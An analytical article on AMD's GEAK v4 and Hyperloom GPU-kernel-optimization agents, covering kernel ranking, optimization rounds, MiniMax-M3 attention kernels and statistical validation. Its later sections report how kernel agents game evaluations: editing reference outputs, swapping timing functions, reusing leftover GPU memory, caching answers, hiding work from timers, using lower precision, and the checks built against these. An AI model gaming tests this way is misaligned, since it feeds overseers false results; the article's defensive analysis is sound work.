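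The example also shows a flaw in the rule. At the start, optimizing attention would have saved 12% of the running time, compared with 10% for the GEMM, but attention had a lower priority. This happens because a kernel with no room for improvement has a speedup of 1x, so its priority equals its share of GPU time when it should be zero. If attention now becomes twice as fast, the GEMM's share rises to 51.3% and its priority to 53.8, which puts it first again. Optimizing it would save 2.4% of the running time, while optimizing normalization, which has a priority of 17.3, would save 3.8%. Ranking kernels by time saved would avoid this problem and would need no extra data.

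The flaw probably wastes GEAK's time more often than it makes GEAK miss a good kernel. GEAK tries up to three head kernels by default, so in this example it would try both the GEMM and attention. It also keeps a record of failed directions within a run, and the System Architect may not follow the formula exactly. In AMD's comparison of a minor kernel with the main GEMM, ranking by the product gives the same order as ranking by time saved.

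### Fast, default and deep runs

The mode determines how far GEAK gets through the list. Users choose it in plain language, for example by adding "deep mode" to the request. Default mode runs ConfigSweep, HeadKernel and Milestone in sequence. It stops when it has used up its kernel tasks or when improving the remaining kernels would gain too little.

Fast mode skips the settings sweep and goes straight to the head kernels, so it best suits a server that is already tuned. It works on several kernels at once and has a 5-hour limit. Deep mode allows 24 hours for head kernels. It searches many combinations of kernel and backend, shares findings between them, and stops early if progress levels off.

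AMD's announcement of GEAK v4 includes Milestone in its description of deep mode, but the API reference and user guide omit it. The reference is probably more reliable, since it documents the program's actual options.

The interface Hyperloom uses to call GEAK times out after 12 hours by default, and none of the documented handoff fields sets GEAK's mode. A user who gives Hyperloom 24 hours therefore probably gets a default-mode GEAK run of at most 12 hours in each cycle, with the rest going to other phases.

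### Where the choice can go wrong

The achievable speedup is the least certain number in the ranking, because no one can measure it before doing the work. The System Architect can draw on rooflines and AMD's database of kernel knowledge, but a roofline is an upper limit, and the best practical kernel may fall well short of it. The speedup also depends on how long the search lasts. In AMD's tests on a set of head kernels, the average speedup rose from 1.30x with 47 minutes of work per kernel to 1.51x with 104 minutes, so an estimate that suits a short run may be too low for a long one.

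An estimate that is too high uses up one of GEAK's kernel tasks, but the error shows when the measured gain falls short. An estimate that is too low can do more harm, because GEAK may never try the kernel and discover the error. As a safeguard, the default settings stop GEAK from silently dropping a head kernel that dominates the profile, with the cut-off at 30% of GPU time.

Earlier versions of Hyperloom overlooked important kernels. Until version 0.3, AMD says, it ranked kernels by type, with Triton kernels first and hipBLASLt kernels last. It ranked some mixture-of-experts kernels too low and skipped others after misclassifying them as vendor code, though both groups were bottlenecks. Version 0.3 began ranking kernels by rooflines and share of running time. Version 0.5 fixed traces that had missed kernels launched through HIP graphs. Hyperloom had also missed kernels with a large share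 of GPU time because it took its candidates only from TraceLens's written report, and version 0.6 recovered them.

Even a complete profile can mislead if a kernel's share of GPU time differs from its share of total running time. AMD's documentation of the exchange with GEAK includes a sample record for a grouped GEMM kernel that took 57% of GPU time and became 1.63x faster. Amdahl's law predicts a 28% gain in throughput, but the record shows 12.2%. The sample may be partly illustrative. If it describes a real run, the GPU may have been idle for much of the time, or the kernel may have improved less in the server than in its standalone test. Either way, the ranking would have implied about twice the time saving that the server achieved.

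The load may be the most common source of error, because the user has to supply it and can easily leave the defaults in place. GEAK defaults to 64 concurrent requests with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, and its benchmark uses random data. Shan and colleagues collected about three months of coding-agent traffic from their own firm and found a median input of 140,000 tokens and a median output of 396. With an unlimited cache, the server would already hold 99.2% of the input from earlier requests.

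A typical request of that kind would leave only about 1,100 new prompt tokens to process, close to GEAK's default, but each decode step would attend to 140,000 earlier tokens instead of one or two thousand. Attention could then take a far larger share of the time, and a dense linear kernel that ranked first under the default load might rank much lower.

Hyperloom offers partial remedies. SWEEP can reveal that a kernel helps only at the original load, but by then GEAK has already worked on it. Hyperloom also has an optional mode that replays recorded agent traffic instead of synthetic requests. But in AMD's July documentation, the handoff to GEAK still specifies random data, so the recorded traffic may influence GEAK's choice only through the profile Hyperloom passes on.

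## How GEAK writes and improves a kernel

After GEAK chooses a kernel, its end-to-end program calls a second program, kernel_workflow, which works on that kernel outside the model server. Users can also start kernel_workflow directly from Claude Code by naming a kernel and, optionally, an area to focus on.

### Capturing the kernel's real work

To build a kernel's standalone test, the Kernel Extractor loads a recording script over the function that calls the kernel in the running server. The script saves the matrix shapes of real calls along with sample inputs and outputs. The extractor puts these in a folder with the kernel's source code and a test program. The saved outputs are the reference for every later version of the kernel, and the agents may not change them.

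Recording shapes is safer than deriving them from a description of the model. According to vLLM, when MiniMax-M3 is split across eight GPUs, each GPU gets eight of the 64 query heads, but there are only four key-value heads, so each GPU holds a copy of one. The combined attention projection on each GPU is therefore wider than an eighth of the original, and an engineer who divided the original width by eight would tune the kernel for a matrix size that never occurs.

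kernel_workflow can start in either of two modes. In optimize mode it loads the existing kernel. In author mode an agent writes a new one from a specification of the operation, in Triton, FlyDSL, HIP or CK, and the program then improves it in the same way. For each head kernel, GEAK by default writes versions in at most two languages, FlyDSL and Triton. A change of language can matter a lot: the 96% throughput gain that AMD reports for Qwen3-14B came from replacing a Triton GEMM with one in FlyDSL.

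### A round of optimization

Before changing anything, the agents read the code, time the starting kernel on the captured shapes and run a hardware profiler on it. The profile helps them work out whether memory bandwidth, arithmetic or a shortage of registers is holding the kernel back. The work then proceeds in rounds, with these agents:

- The Director prepares an isolated workspace, protects the original kernel as the baseline, and measures the final result against it.
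- The TechLead chooses two or three directions per round that overlap as little as possible. It keeps notes from round to round but doesn't edit the kernel or run benchmarks.
- Specialist engineers each pursue one direction in a separate copy of the code. Their specialties are algorithms, memory, compute, and the host-side code that launches the kernel.
- A deep-explore engineer attempts a broader rewrite when smaller changes no longer seem enough.
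- The Verify Engineer applies each patch to a clean copy and measures it again.
- The Integrator tries to combine the patches that passed.

Kernels that AMD optimized with GEAK version 3 illustrate the four specialties. In a kernel that sorts laser-scanner points into 3D boxes, one thread scanned all the points for each box. GEAK changed the algorithm so that many threads shared the scan, and it also changed how the host allocated memory. In a normalization kernel, GEAK moved the parameter loads earlier so that they overlapped with a calculation that didn't need them.

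The compute example is a kernel that chose MXFP4 scales by taking the base-2 logarithm of a block's largest value and rounding down. A 32-bit floating-point number already stores that result in its exponent bits, with 127 added. For the value 5, the logarithm is about 2.32, which rounds down to 2, and the exponent bits hold 2 + 127 = 129. GEAK's version reads those bits and subtracts a constant, which takes much less computation than a logarithm.

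At the end of a round, GEAK commits the Integrator's combined patch only if it beats the best individual patch. Suppose a memory change makes a kernel 1.20x faster and a compute change makes it 1.10x faster. If the gains were independent, the combined speedup would be 1.32x. But both changes might need extra registers, and the combination might reach only 1.15x. GEAK would then commit the memory change alone. GEAK profiles the committed version and starts the next round from it. By default, an improvement must be at least 2% to count.

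The engineers write code in parallel but take turns on each GPU, since two benchmarks running on one chip would distort each other's timings. AMD sets the default budget at six optimization tasks per kernel, and a deep-explore engineer uses two. With two or three directions per round, six tasks allow only two or three rounds, so the TechLead's early choices matter a good deal.

As in the end-to-end program, fixed JavaScript code controls the process, and language models make the judgments. The code gives each agent an hour by default. AMD assigns the stopping conditions to the JavaScript program but also lists deciding when to stop among the TechLead's duties, so the two roles overlap more than AMD's summary suggests. The TechLead can probably end a run early, while the program enforces the limits.

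### A kernel that started out slower

AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* follows GEAK through several rounds of work on one kernel, which computes attention for the model DeepSeek V4. GEAK had to translate the kernel from a PyTorch reference into Triton. AMD credits this job to version 3 of GEAK, which already worked in rounds.

GEAK's first Triton kernel for decode ran at 0.66x the reference's speed on average across 26 test configurations. The first round of changes moved the fetching and unpacking of cached data from separate PyTorch operations into the kernel. The next round used a single code path for both sets of cached data that the model reads. Choosing block sizes to suit each workload then raised the average above 3.7x. Finally, GEAK removed repeated address calculations and split small jobs into more parallel pieces, which raised the average to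 4.94x.

The PyTorch baseline came from a test suite, so the final figure is weak evidence of how the kernel would compare with an expert's. But the sequence shows why author mode needs the optimization loop, since a system that judged new kernels on their first version would have discarded this one.

It also shows why GEAK measures every idea. Some changes reduced memory traffic, which should help a kernel that waits for memory, but made the kernel slower because they needed more registers. When a kernel uses too many registers, the chip either runs fewer threads at once or moves some of the data to slower memory.

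### Scoring a kernel on several shapes

A kernel usually has to handle several matrix shapes, and a change can help some and hurt others. kernel_workflow combines the results into one score:

speedup = geometric mean of (baseline time / optimized time)

For n shapes, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. Here is an invented example with three shapes:

| Rows in the input | Baseline time | Optimized time | Speedup |
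|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 ms | 0.05 ms | 2.00x |
| 64 | 0.40 ms | 0.32 ms | 1.25x |
| 8,192 | 2.00 ms | 2.50 ms | 0.80x |

The score is the geometric mean, the cube root of 2.00 × 1.25 × 0.80, or 1.26x. A geometric mean suits ratios because equal and opposite changes cancel. If one shape became twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean would be 1x, while an ordinary average would be 1.25x.

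The weakness of this score is that every shape counts equally, however much time the server spends on it. When kernel_workflow has a workload profile, it therefore uses what AMD calls a time-weighted ratio of sums. The natural way to write this, with n as the number of calls for each shape, is:

speedup = sum of (n × baseline time) / sum of (n × optimized time)

Suppose the server makes 200 calls with one row, 1,000 with 64 rows and 60 with 8,192 rows. The baseline total is 20 + 400 + 120 = 540 milliseconds and the optimized total is 10 + 320 + 150 = 480, so the speedup is 1.13x. Using the new kernel for the two smaller sizes and the old one for 8,192 rows would be best, raising the speedup to 1.20x. If the server called all three shapes equally often, using the new kernel for all of them would slow the server down to 0.87x its baseline speed, even though the geometric mean of the three speedups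 would still be 1.26x.

The weighted score is reliable only if its weights are accurate. GEAK can take the weights from a trace of the server, but it can also fall back on the serving conditions or a prior estimate.

### What GEAK knows before it starts

perf_knowledge is a reference library on AMD kernels. Agents can search it by operation, programming language or library, GPU generation, number format and regime. An engineer working on an MXFP8 GEMM for decode on the MI355X, for example, could look up that combination for relevant facts and recipes.

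Expert skills are recipes that people wrote. Each one specifies when it applies and includes evidence from earlier tests. If a recipe matches the job, GEAK tries to reproduce it before exploring other ideas. Learned cards come from GEAK's own runs.

The end-to-end program leaves expert skills off by default, which is relevant to the claim that no human engineer worked on the kernel behind the 21.8% figure. Unless someone switched the skills on, that run didn't use the experts' recipes, but it could still use perf_knowledge, which AMD describes as curated.

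AMD allows stored knowledge to add candidates to a search but never to replace a measurement, and learned cards can't remove candidates. These limits make sense because kernel advice goes out of date and often doesn't transfer between chips. For example, a trick for decoding MXFP4 weights in software could help on the MI300X but be pointless on the MI355X, which converts them with a single instruction.

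Under this rule, a bad card can't get a slow kernel accepted, but it can use up one of six tasks that might have gone to a better idea. A card could also indirectly lower a kernel's priority. The System Architect curates the learned cards and estimates how much faster each kernel could become. If it reads that grouped GEMM stalled at around 1.1x, it may lower its estimate for that kernel, which would move the kernel down the ranking without formally excluding it.

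GEAK does rule out directions that failed earlier in the same run, which is more reasonable because that evidence comes from the same kernel on the same machine.

### How MiniMax-M3 chooses what to read

AMD's most detailed example of GEAK v4's code comes from work on MiniMax-M3. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier tokens, but MiniMax-M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. It divides the earlier tokens into blocks of 128, and a small component called the indexer scores each block. According to Fireworks AI's *Kernel optimization for MiniMax M3 on NVIDIA Blackwell*, the model then selects the 16 highest-scoring blocks and computes exact attention over those. At the end of an 8,192-token prompt there are 64 blocks, so the model attends to 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the total.

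GEAK made two main changes, one to the attention kernel for prefill and one to the indexer's scoring kernel for decode. Both kernels were already written in Triton, and GEAK did not change the language.

### Splitting the 128-token block

For each selected block, the prefill kernel multiplies the queries by 128 keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and computes a weighted sum of 128 values. The original kernel did each step for the whole block at once. GEAK's version splits the block into smaller tiles and goes through all the steps for one tile before starting the next. GEAK couldn't choose a smaller block because the model's cache requires a block size of 128, as AMD notes in its instructions for serving the model.

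The difficulty is that each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and that sum isn't available until the end. The original kernel already solved this across blocks by keeping running totals, and GEAK applied the same method to tiles.

Here is a small example with four tokens. Their scores are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The kernel uses powers of 2 and subtracts the largest score first, so that the numbers stay small. With all four tokens together, the largest score is 4:

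- The unnormalized weights are 2⁻³, 2⁻¹, 2⁰ and 2⁻², or 0.125, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.875.
- The weighted values add up to 1.25 + 10 + 30 + 10 = 51.25.
- The result is 51.25 / 1.875 = 27.33.

Now suppose the kernel splits the tokens into two tiles of two. In the first tile the largest score is 3, so the weights are 0.25 and 1. The weights add up to 1.25 and the weighted values to 22.5. The second tile contains a score of 4, so the kernel multiplies both running totals by 2⁻¹ to put them on the new scale, which gives 0.625 and 11.25. It then adds the second tile's totals, 1.25 and 40. The sums are again 1.875 and 51.25, so the result is the same. On real hardware, adding numbers in a different order can cause tiny rounding differences.

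AMD's only explanation for the gain is that the full block can be an inefficient shape for the chip's matrix instructions and fast on-chip memory. The matrix instructions are probably part of the reason. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's mostly work on 16-by-16 tiles, while Nvidia's have grown with each generation. AMD's hardware has to cut a 128-token block into small pieces anyway, so handling the whole block in one step brings little benefit.

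Large tiles also use more memory. If each key and each value consists of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, a block's keys take 32 kilobytes and its values another 32. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* lists 160 kilobytes of fast memory for each of the chip's processors, enough for two such pairs. With 32-token tiles, a pair would take 16 kilobytes and ten would fit. More groups of threads could then share a processor, and some could calculate while others waited for data. Smaller tiles can also free up registers, with the same benefit.

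These sizes are only illustrative, because AMD's published code leaves the tile size as a parameter and a kernel may keep some of the data in registers. Tiles can also be too small, since each one adds a pass through the loop and another adjustment of the running totals. Finding the best size requires measurement, a kind of search GEAK can do with little effort.

### Multiplying and adding for a single query

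During decode, the indexer scores each block of 128 keys against a new token's query. The kernel multiplies the matrix of keys by the query and takes the highest of the 128 results as the block's score. When eight GPUs share MiniMax-M3, each GPU has one index head, and in ordinary decode each request has one new token, so the query matrix has a single column.

The original kernel used a matrix instruction even when there was only one query. If the instruction works on 16 columns, 15 of them are padding in that case. GEAK added a separate path for a single query, which multiplies each key by the query, element by element, and adds up the products on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The kernel still uses the matrix instruction when there is more than one query. That happens in speculative decoding, where the server checks several guessed tokens together, and when fewer than four GPUs share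 the model and each has several index heads.

Padding can cancel the advantage of matrix hardware. AMD GPUOpen's *AMD matrix cores* lists rates for an older chip, the MI250X. Each processor on it does 1,024 BF16 operations per clock cycle with matrix instructions, compared with 128 ordinary 32-bit operations. If padding leaves only one column in 16 useful, the matrix rate falls to 64 useful operations per cycle, half the ordinary rate.

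Overhead is a likely cause of the gain on the MI355X. Its matrix units are much faster, so wasted arithmetic may not explain it. A matrix instruction works across a whole group of threads, so the kernel must first arrange the data among them in the right layout. Each piece of the indexer's work is too small to make up for the setup time. With 64 requests and one index head, vLLM's Triton code divides the scoring into 4,096 pieces, each about one block long after an 8K prompt. The server repeats the scoring in 57 layers for every token, or roughly 58,000 times during a 1K reply.

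GEAK's solution may not be the best one available. vLLM also has an indexer for AMD GPUs that uses 8-bit matrix instructions for both prefill and decode. GEAK's result shows that multiplying and adding outperformed the matrix instruction within one Triton kernel, which doesn't establish that this approach suits the hardware best in general.

### The effect on the server

Together, the two changes raised MiniMax-M3's throughput by 42.2%, from 1,183.8 to 1,683.3 tokens per second, and cut the median time to first token from 1,896 to 937 milliseconds. AMD reports that accuracy on GSM8K was effectively unchanged. It gives only a combined result, so the contribution of each change is unknown. The prefill change could account for almost all of both the shorter wait for the first token and the faster output after it.

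The time per output token fell by 15.2 milliseconds, or about 15.5 seconds over the 1,023 tokens after the first in a reply. While generating those tokens, the server also processes new prompts from other users. With 64 requests in steady rotation, a typical reply overlaps with about 63 new prompts. If each prompt took a quarter of a second less, that would account for the 15.5 seconds without any improvement to the decode kernel. A saving of that size is plausible because the time to first token fell by almost a second, though some of that drop was probably less time spent queuing.

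The decode change may still have helped. Benchmarking each change on its own would show whether it did, and which change to try first on another model with sparse attention.

### From version 1 to version 4

The first GEAK, from 2025, wrote Triton kernels from short descriptions. A module called the Generator wrote a kernel, and the Evaluator tested it. If the kernel failed, the Reflector used the error message to propose a fix. If it worked, the Optimizer suggested ways to make it faster, using a list of earlier attempts ranked by performance. AMD found that the agent could keep trying and failing to fix the same bug, which it called the "debugging trap". It therefore capped the number of repairs, after which the agent had to start again with a new strategy.

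Version 2 added an evolutionary search that produced several variants of a kernel at a time, along with feedback from a hardware profiler. A related agent extended the approach to HIP. Version 3 could work across a whole code repository, and it introduced much of the present loop: a fixed test, agents in separate workspaces, and a best patch carried over to the next round. It also had a specialized routine for choosing among existing GEMM kernels.

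In version 4, AMD replaced the general-purpose workers with specialists, added the server-level program, and moved the control code from Python to JavaScript inside Claude Code. The use of parallel agents has changed the most since version 1, which ran independent copies of the entire system in the hope that one would find a good kernel. Version 4's engineer agents start from the same kernel and work on different parts of the problem, so one round can keep improvements from several of them.

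## How a speedup is checked and cheating prevented

When an engineer agent reports a faster kernel, the timing may have been lucky, the test may have run the old code, or the kernel may be fast because it skips part of the work. GEAK therefore checks each patch on the kernel alone and then in the model server before counting it towards a throughput gain.

### From a patch to an accepted change

When an engineer agent reports a speedup, say 1.20x on a dense linear kernel, the Verify Engineer ignores that number, applies the patch to a clean copy of the code, and tests and times the kernel again. AMD keeps each workspace's build cache separate so that a test can't pick up a compiled kernel left over from another attempt. It also leaves the source history out of the workspaces because an agent might find a ready-made answer in it.

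If the speedup holds up, the Integrator loads the kernel into the server as a reversible overlay that doesn't change the installed packages. The kernel then has to pass three tests listed in AMD's description of the pipeline.

The Integrator first needs proof that the server is running the new kernel. Servers choose among kernels at run time, so the old one may still be running. In that case GEAK would be comparing two identical servers, and any difference would be noise. AMD calls this step "engagement proof" but doesn't define what counts as proof. A profiler trace that lists the new kernel under load would be enough.

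GEAK then compares the old and new versions back to back, in runs that AMD describes as interleaved. The order matters because a server's speed can drift. For example, two identical versions might be tested on a server that speeds up slightly with each run, producing 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 tokens per second. If the old version takes the first two runs and the new one the last two, their averages are 1,002 and 1,010, a false gain of 0.8%. Alternating them gives averages of 1,004 and 1,008, a false gain of 0.4%, which is within GEAK's default noise band of 0.5%, so GEAK would correctly reject the change.

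Finally, the Integrator compares the text that the two versions produce. By default it uses greedy parity, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring next token and the new output has to match the old. If two candidate tokens score 10.02 and 10.01, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. AMD considers an exact match too strict for formats such as FP8 and MXFP4, and tells users to test accuracy on GSM8K instead. The same reasoning applies to MXFP8, the format of the kernel behind the 21.8% figure.

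AMD says GEAK's result file can also list output parity as "n/a" or "unknown". A throughput gain in that file therefore does not prove that the outputs matched.

### The Director's number

At the end of a run, the Director measures the server with all accepted changes against the original baseline, and this measurement is the official result.

This last measurement corrects a bias that the earlier tests can't avoid. GEAK keeps changes that measured well, and some of them did so by luck. Suppose the measured difference between two identical versions typically varies by 0.5%. Useless changes that happened to measure above a 0.5% gain would then show an average gain of about 0.76%, and five of them would add up to almost 4%. A fresh measurement of all five together would most likely show a gain close to zero.

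If Hyperloom started the run, it treats GEAK's result as provisional and benchmarks the server again. AMD says this second test uses Hyperloom's own harness, the programs that start the server, send requests and record the times. But the two tests can share settings and a benchmark program, so a mistake in the shared settings or program could affect both results in the same way.

AMD says that under this arrangement "no single agent can fake a win". This is a reasonable claim, because an engineer's exaggerated result, a leftover file or a lucky run is unlikely to survive two or three new measurements. But the Verify Engineer, the Integrator and the Director are all parts of GEAK, and they work on the same machine, with AMD's scripts and the load the user chose. By default, a run that Hyperloom starts uses Claude Opus 4.8, and agents built on the same model may well overlook the same problem.

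Independent confirmation would require people with no stake in the result to choose their own baseline and load and measure the gain on their own hardware.

### A 0.5% band and two repeats

By default, AMD sets the noise band at 0.5% and times two runs for each measurement. AMD's sample settings use 192 requests with replies of 1,024 tokens, on a server that produces 1,485 tokens per second. At that rate, a run would take about 132 seconds, and 0.5% of that is about two-thirds of a second.

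Whether 0.5% is strict enough depends on how much the server varies from run to run. Call the standard deviation of a single run s. The average of two runs has a standard deviation of s/√2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(s²/2 + s²/2) = s. If the variation is random and follows a normal distribution, a change with no effect passes this often:

| Standard deviation of one run | Chance that a useless change passes |
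|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 2% | 40% |

The default works well on a steady server. But at a standard deviation of 0.5%, a run that tried ten useless changes would have an 82% chance of accepting at least one. Eight repeats instead of two would cut the chance of accepting each useless change from 16% to 2%. The band also makes GEAK reject some real improvements, since a true gain of exactly 0.5% passes only half the time.

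AMD says the Director records the baseline's noise band during setup, which suggests that GEAK measures the band, but the reference lists a fixed default. If GEAK widens the band on a noisy server, the table overstates the problem.

Noise between runs could not produce a gain of 21.8%. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of 2%, the gain would be almost eleven times as large.

A weak baseline can exaggerate a speedup. For example, a server might produce 1,000 tokens per second with a badly chosen kernel when an existing option would raise that to 1,200. A new kernel that reaches 1,218 is 21.8% faster than the original setup but only 1.5% faster than the existing option. Both gains exceed the noise band, so passing that test doesn't establish which comparison matters. The settings sweep in GEAK's default mode lowers this risk, but it can miss a good option.

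The band also doesn't show whether the load was realistic, since both versions serve the same requests. AMD warns that GEAK validates its kernels at only one combination of prompt length, reply length and concurrency, and advises users to repeat the output comparison for any other combination. Hyperloom's SWEEP phase measures throughput at several other combinations, which is a better safeguard against an unrealistic load than a narrower band would be.

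### What 200 questions can detect

The GSM8K test is off by default. When a user turns it on, the model answers 200 questions, each preceded by five worked examples, and only an exact match with the correct answer counts. The Integrator accepts the new kernel if:

new score ≥ baseline score − 0.01

On 200 questions, a tolerance of 0.01 is two questions. If the baseline answers 190 correctly, the new version needs at least 188.

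Both versions answer the same questions, which makes the test much more sensitive than its size suggests. If each version had its own random set of 200 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 questions, and a harmless kernel would fail more than a quarter of the time. With a shared set, only questions whose result changes affect the comparison. The kernel passes when b − c is at most 2, where b is the number of answers that go from right to wrong and c is the number that go from wrong to right.

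The table below estimates how often a damaging kernel would pass. The first column is the share of all questions that the kernel causes the model to get wrong. The last column also accounts for harmless flips from rounding, assuming an average of two in each direction. The real rate will differ between models.

| Questions spoiled by the kernel | Chance of passing without other flips | Chance of passing with rounding flips |
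|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 1% | 68% | 59% |
| 2% | 24% | 30% |
| 3% | 6% | 13% |
| 5% | under 1% | 2% |

So the test is good at catching a loss of five percentage points but poor at catching a loss of two. Using all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's full test set with the same tolerance would reduce the 30% in the table to about 4%, but the test would take longer.

Kernel bugs often do far more damage than that. Shan and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts kernel in AMD's AITER library that used a block of memory without first clearing it. The model still wrote fluent text but scored 0 on GSM8K. A test of twenty questions would have been enough to reveal the bug.

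The number of questions sent at once may matter more than the total number in the test. Shan and colleagues also report a fault in DeepSeek-R1 on AMD hardware that lowered its GSM8K score from about 94% to about 80%, but only at a concurrency of 64. At that concurrency, the 200-question test would very likely catch such a fault, since it would cause about 28 more wrong answers. But GEAK's GSM8K script sends 32 questions at a time by default, while its default serving load is 64 requests. Unless the workflow overrides the script's default, a kernel with a similar fault could pass.

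The GSM8K test is also weak because its prompts are short. MiniMax-M3's sparse attention skips blocks only when there are more than 2,048 earlier tokens. A GSM8K prompt with five examples is usually around a thousand tokens long, and the answers are short, so the model would normally select every block. An indexer kernel that ranked the blocks in the wrong order would then not change the score, but it could ruin answers to long prompts. A test in which the model has to find a fact in a long document would be better at catching this error.

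Since version 0.9, Hyperloom stops if the baseline produces no accuracy result, so that it doesn't optimize a server that may already be broken. A later version added a `--no-eval` option that turns off accuracy testing for a whole session. AMD states that results from such sessions are not accuracy-validated.

### Safeguards in GEAK and Apex

Shan and colleagues consider it easier to write a kernel than to trust its reported speed, and they found that a good deal of AMD's engineering effort goes into preventing false results. They describe two problems in GEAK and two safeguards in Apex, a separate AMD tool.

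GEAK at one point scored the original kernel instead of the agent's patch. This was a fault in the harness and didn't require any cheating by an agent. It would have made most patches appear to give no speedup, because the original kernel was being compared with itself. It could also have let a broken patch pass the correctness test, because the original kernel gives the right answers. Engagement proof guards against the same kind of mistake in the server.

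The other problem was that an agent could edit the test, for example by changing the reference outputs to match a faulty kernel. AMD added a mode that removes an agent's changes to test files before scoring. Shan and colleagues don't say which version of GEAK has this mode, but it is consistent with version 3, in which GEAK finds or writes its own tests and adjusts the matrix shapes in existing ones. This gives agents a legitimate reason to edit test files, but also an opportunity to weaken them. Version 4 forbids agents from changing the reference outputs.

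Apex exports records of agents' work for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for high scores. A false success does more harm there than in a single optimization run, since training on it would teach the model to cheat. Apex therefore has a tamper detector that looks for code that simply prints "PASS". It also bans certain libraries, so an agent asked to improve a Triton kernel can't call one of AMD's ready-made hipBLASLt or MIOpen kernels instead.

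In GEAK version 4, that last move is a normal result. Its Op Benchmarker is designed to compare hipBLASLt with other options, and a user who wants a faster server has no reason to object if the library is fastest. But a throughput gain isn't enough to show that an AI agent can write kernels, because the gain may come from a kernel that AMD's engineers wrote. Shan and colleagues call the change behind the 21.8% figure a "rewrite", which suggests new code but doesn't confirm it.

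Until version 1.0.0, released a month after the 21.8% figure appeared, Hyperloom's checks let agents propose three environment variables for the server that control which programs and libraries a process loads (LD_PRELOAD, PYTHONPATH and PATH). These variables also reached the benchmark process, so an agent could in principle have used them to replace the function that reads the clock. AMD now filters them out and reports no case of an agent exploiting them.

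### False speedups from other kernel agents

Reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the task the score is meant to measure, has been a persistent problem for kernel agents. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer produced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code, but outside testers could not reproduce the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

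Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used kernel benchmark, describes one exploit of this type. The test runs a reference version first, and its correct answer remains in GPU memory. The new kernel allocates memory for its output, gets the same region, and computes nothing. The test reads the old answer and marks it correct, and the kernel appears extremely fast because it did no work.

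This exploit has a simple fix. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a harness that doesn't release the reference answer's memory until the check is complete, so the new kernel can't be given that memory. Other loopholes need different fixes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x, and introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

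Agents have continued to find loopholes. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions from an agent, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, used in 259 of them, was to calculate in a less precise number format than the task required and convert the result back. Another 134 replaced the timing functions, 100 moved work to a separate GPU queue that the timer didn't measure, and 67 saved the correct answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

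Returning saved answers can make a kernel look absurdly fast. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000x on a mixture-of-experts kernel for this reason. Its remedy was to add rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions, which probably helps but relies on the agent to obey them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses similar instructions only as guidance and enforces the rules through code inspection and checks while the kernel runs.

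The best evidence that enforcement works comes from three competitions to optimize AMD kernels, which both people and coding agents entered. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a system with three layers of checks. Fixed rules look for known tricks, a second check rejects times that the hardware could not physically achieve, and a language model examines submissions for new exploits. When the model flags an exploit with high confidence, the team adds a fixed rule for it. After the system went live, the share of hacked submissions fell about ninefold, from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. A drop this large suggests that the checks work, although the comparison has no control group and neither figure would include cheats that nobody recognized.

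GEAK's server test blocks several of these tricks without a rule for each. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) makes the general case for testing kernels inside a complete serving framework, with the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. A kernel in a live server gets new inputs at every step, so a saved answer soon becomes wrong. Hiding work from a timer doesn't help either, because the benchmark counts tokens as they arrive, and the server can't produce the right token until the work is done.

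Lower precision is harder to rule out this way. A kernel that rounds more coarsely than it should can really make the server faster, so the gain would still appear in the back-to-back comparison, the Director's measurement and Hyperloom's new benchmark. Only the tests of the model's output could reveal the lost precision. AMD advises against requiring an exact match for a model in MXFP8, so the main remaining checks are the kernel's standalone test and the optional 200 questions.

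## What AMD's own measurements show

Almost all the published figures on how much GEAK improves kernels come from AMD. They cover four versions in about a year. AMD changed the test kernels, the GPU and the language model during that time, so a higher score for a later version doesn't always mean a better agent.

### Version 1 and the experts' kernels

In July 2025 the main difficulty was getting a language model to write a kernel that worked at all. AMD tested version 1 of GEAK on 184 Triton kernels adapted from TritonBench, an existing benchmark, and on 30 that Triton experts had written for AMD's open-source projects. On an MI300X, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its language model, GEAK wrote correct versions of 54.9% of the first set and 63.3% of the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that AMD prompted directly, wrote correct versions of about 17% of each set.

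AMD reached those rates by running ten copies of GEAK in parallel and counting a kernel as solved if any copy got it right. A single copy solved about 35% of the larger set and 36% of the smaller one.

AMD measured speed only for the correct kernels, so the average for the experts' set leaves out the 11 that GEAK failed to write. That average was 0.92x, which means GEAK's versions tended to be slower than the originals. One of them, which reverses the order of the numbers in each row, ran 2.26x as fast as the expert's version. If that kernel is among the 19 correct ones, the other 18 averaged about 0.85x.

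The larger set gave an average speedup of 2.59x, but AMD used an ordinary average, which a few extreme ratios can dominate. In one difficulty group, the average was 4.78x on an older MI250 and 1.69x on an MI300X, although GEAK solved nearly the same number of kernels on both (23 and 22). AMD also warned that the larger set has at most six tests per kernel, so some faulty kernels may have passed.

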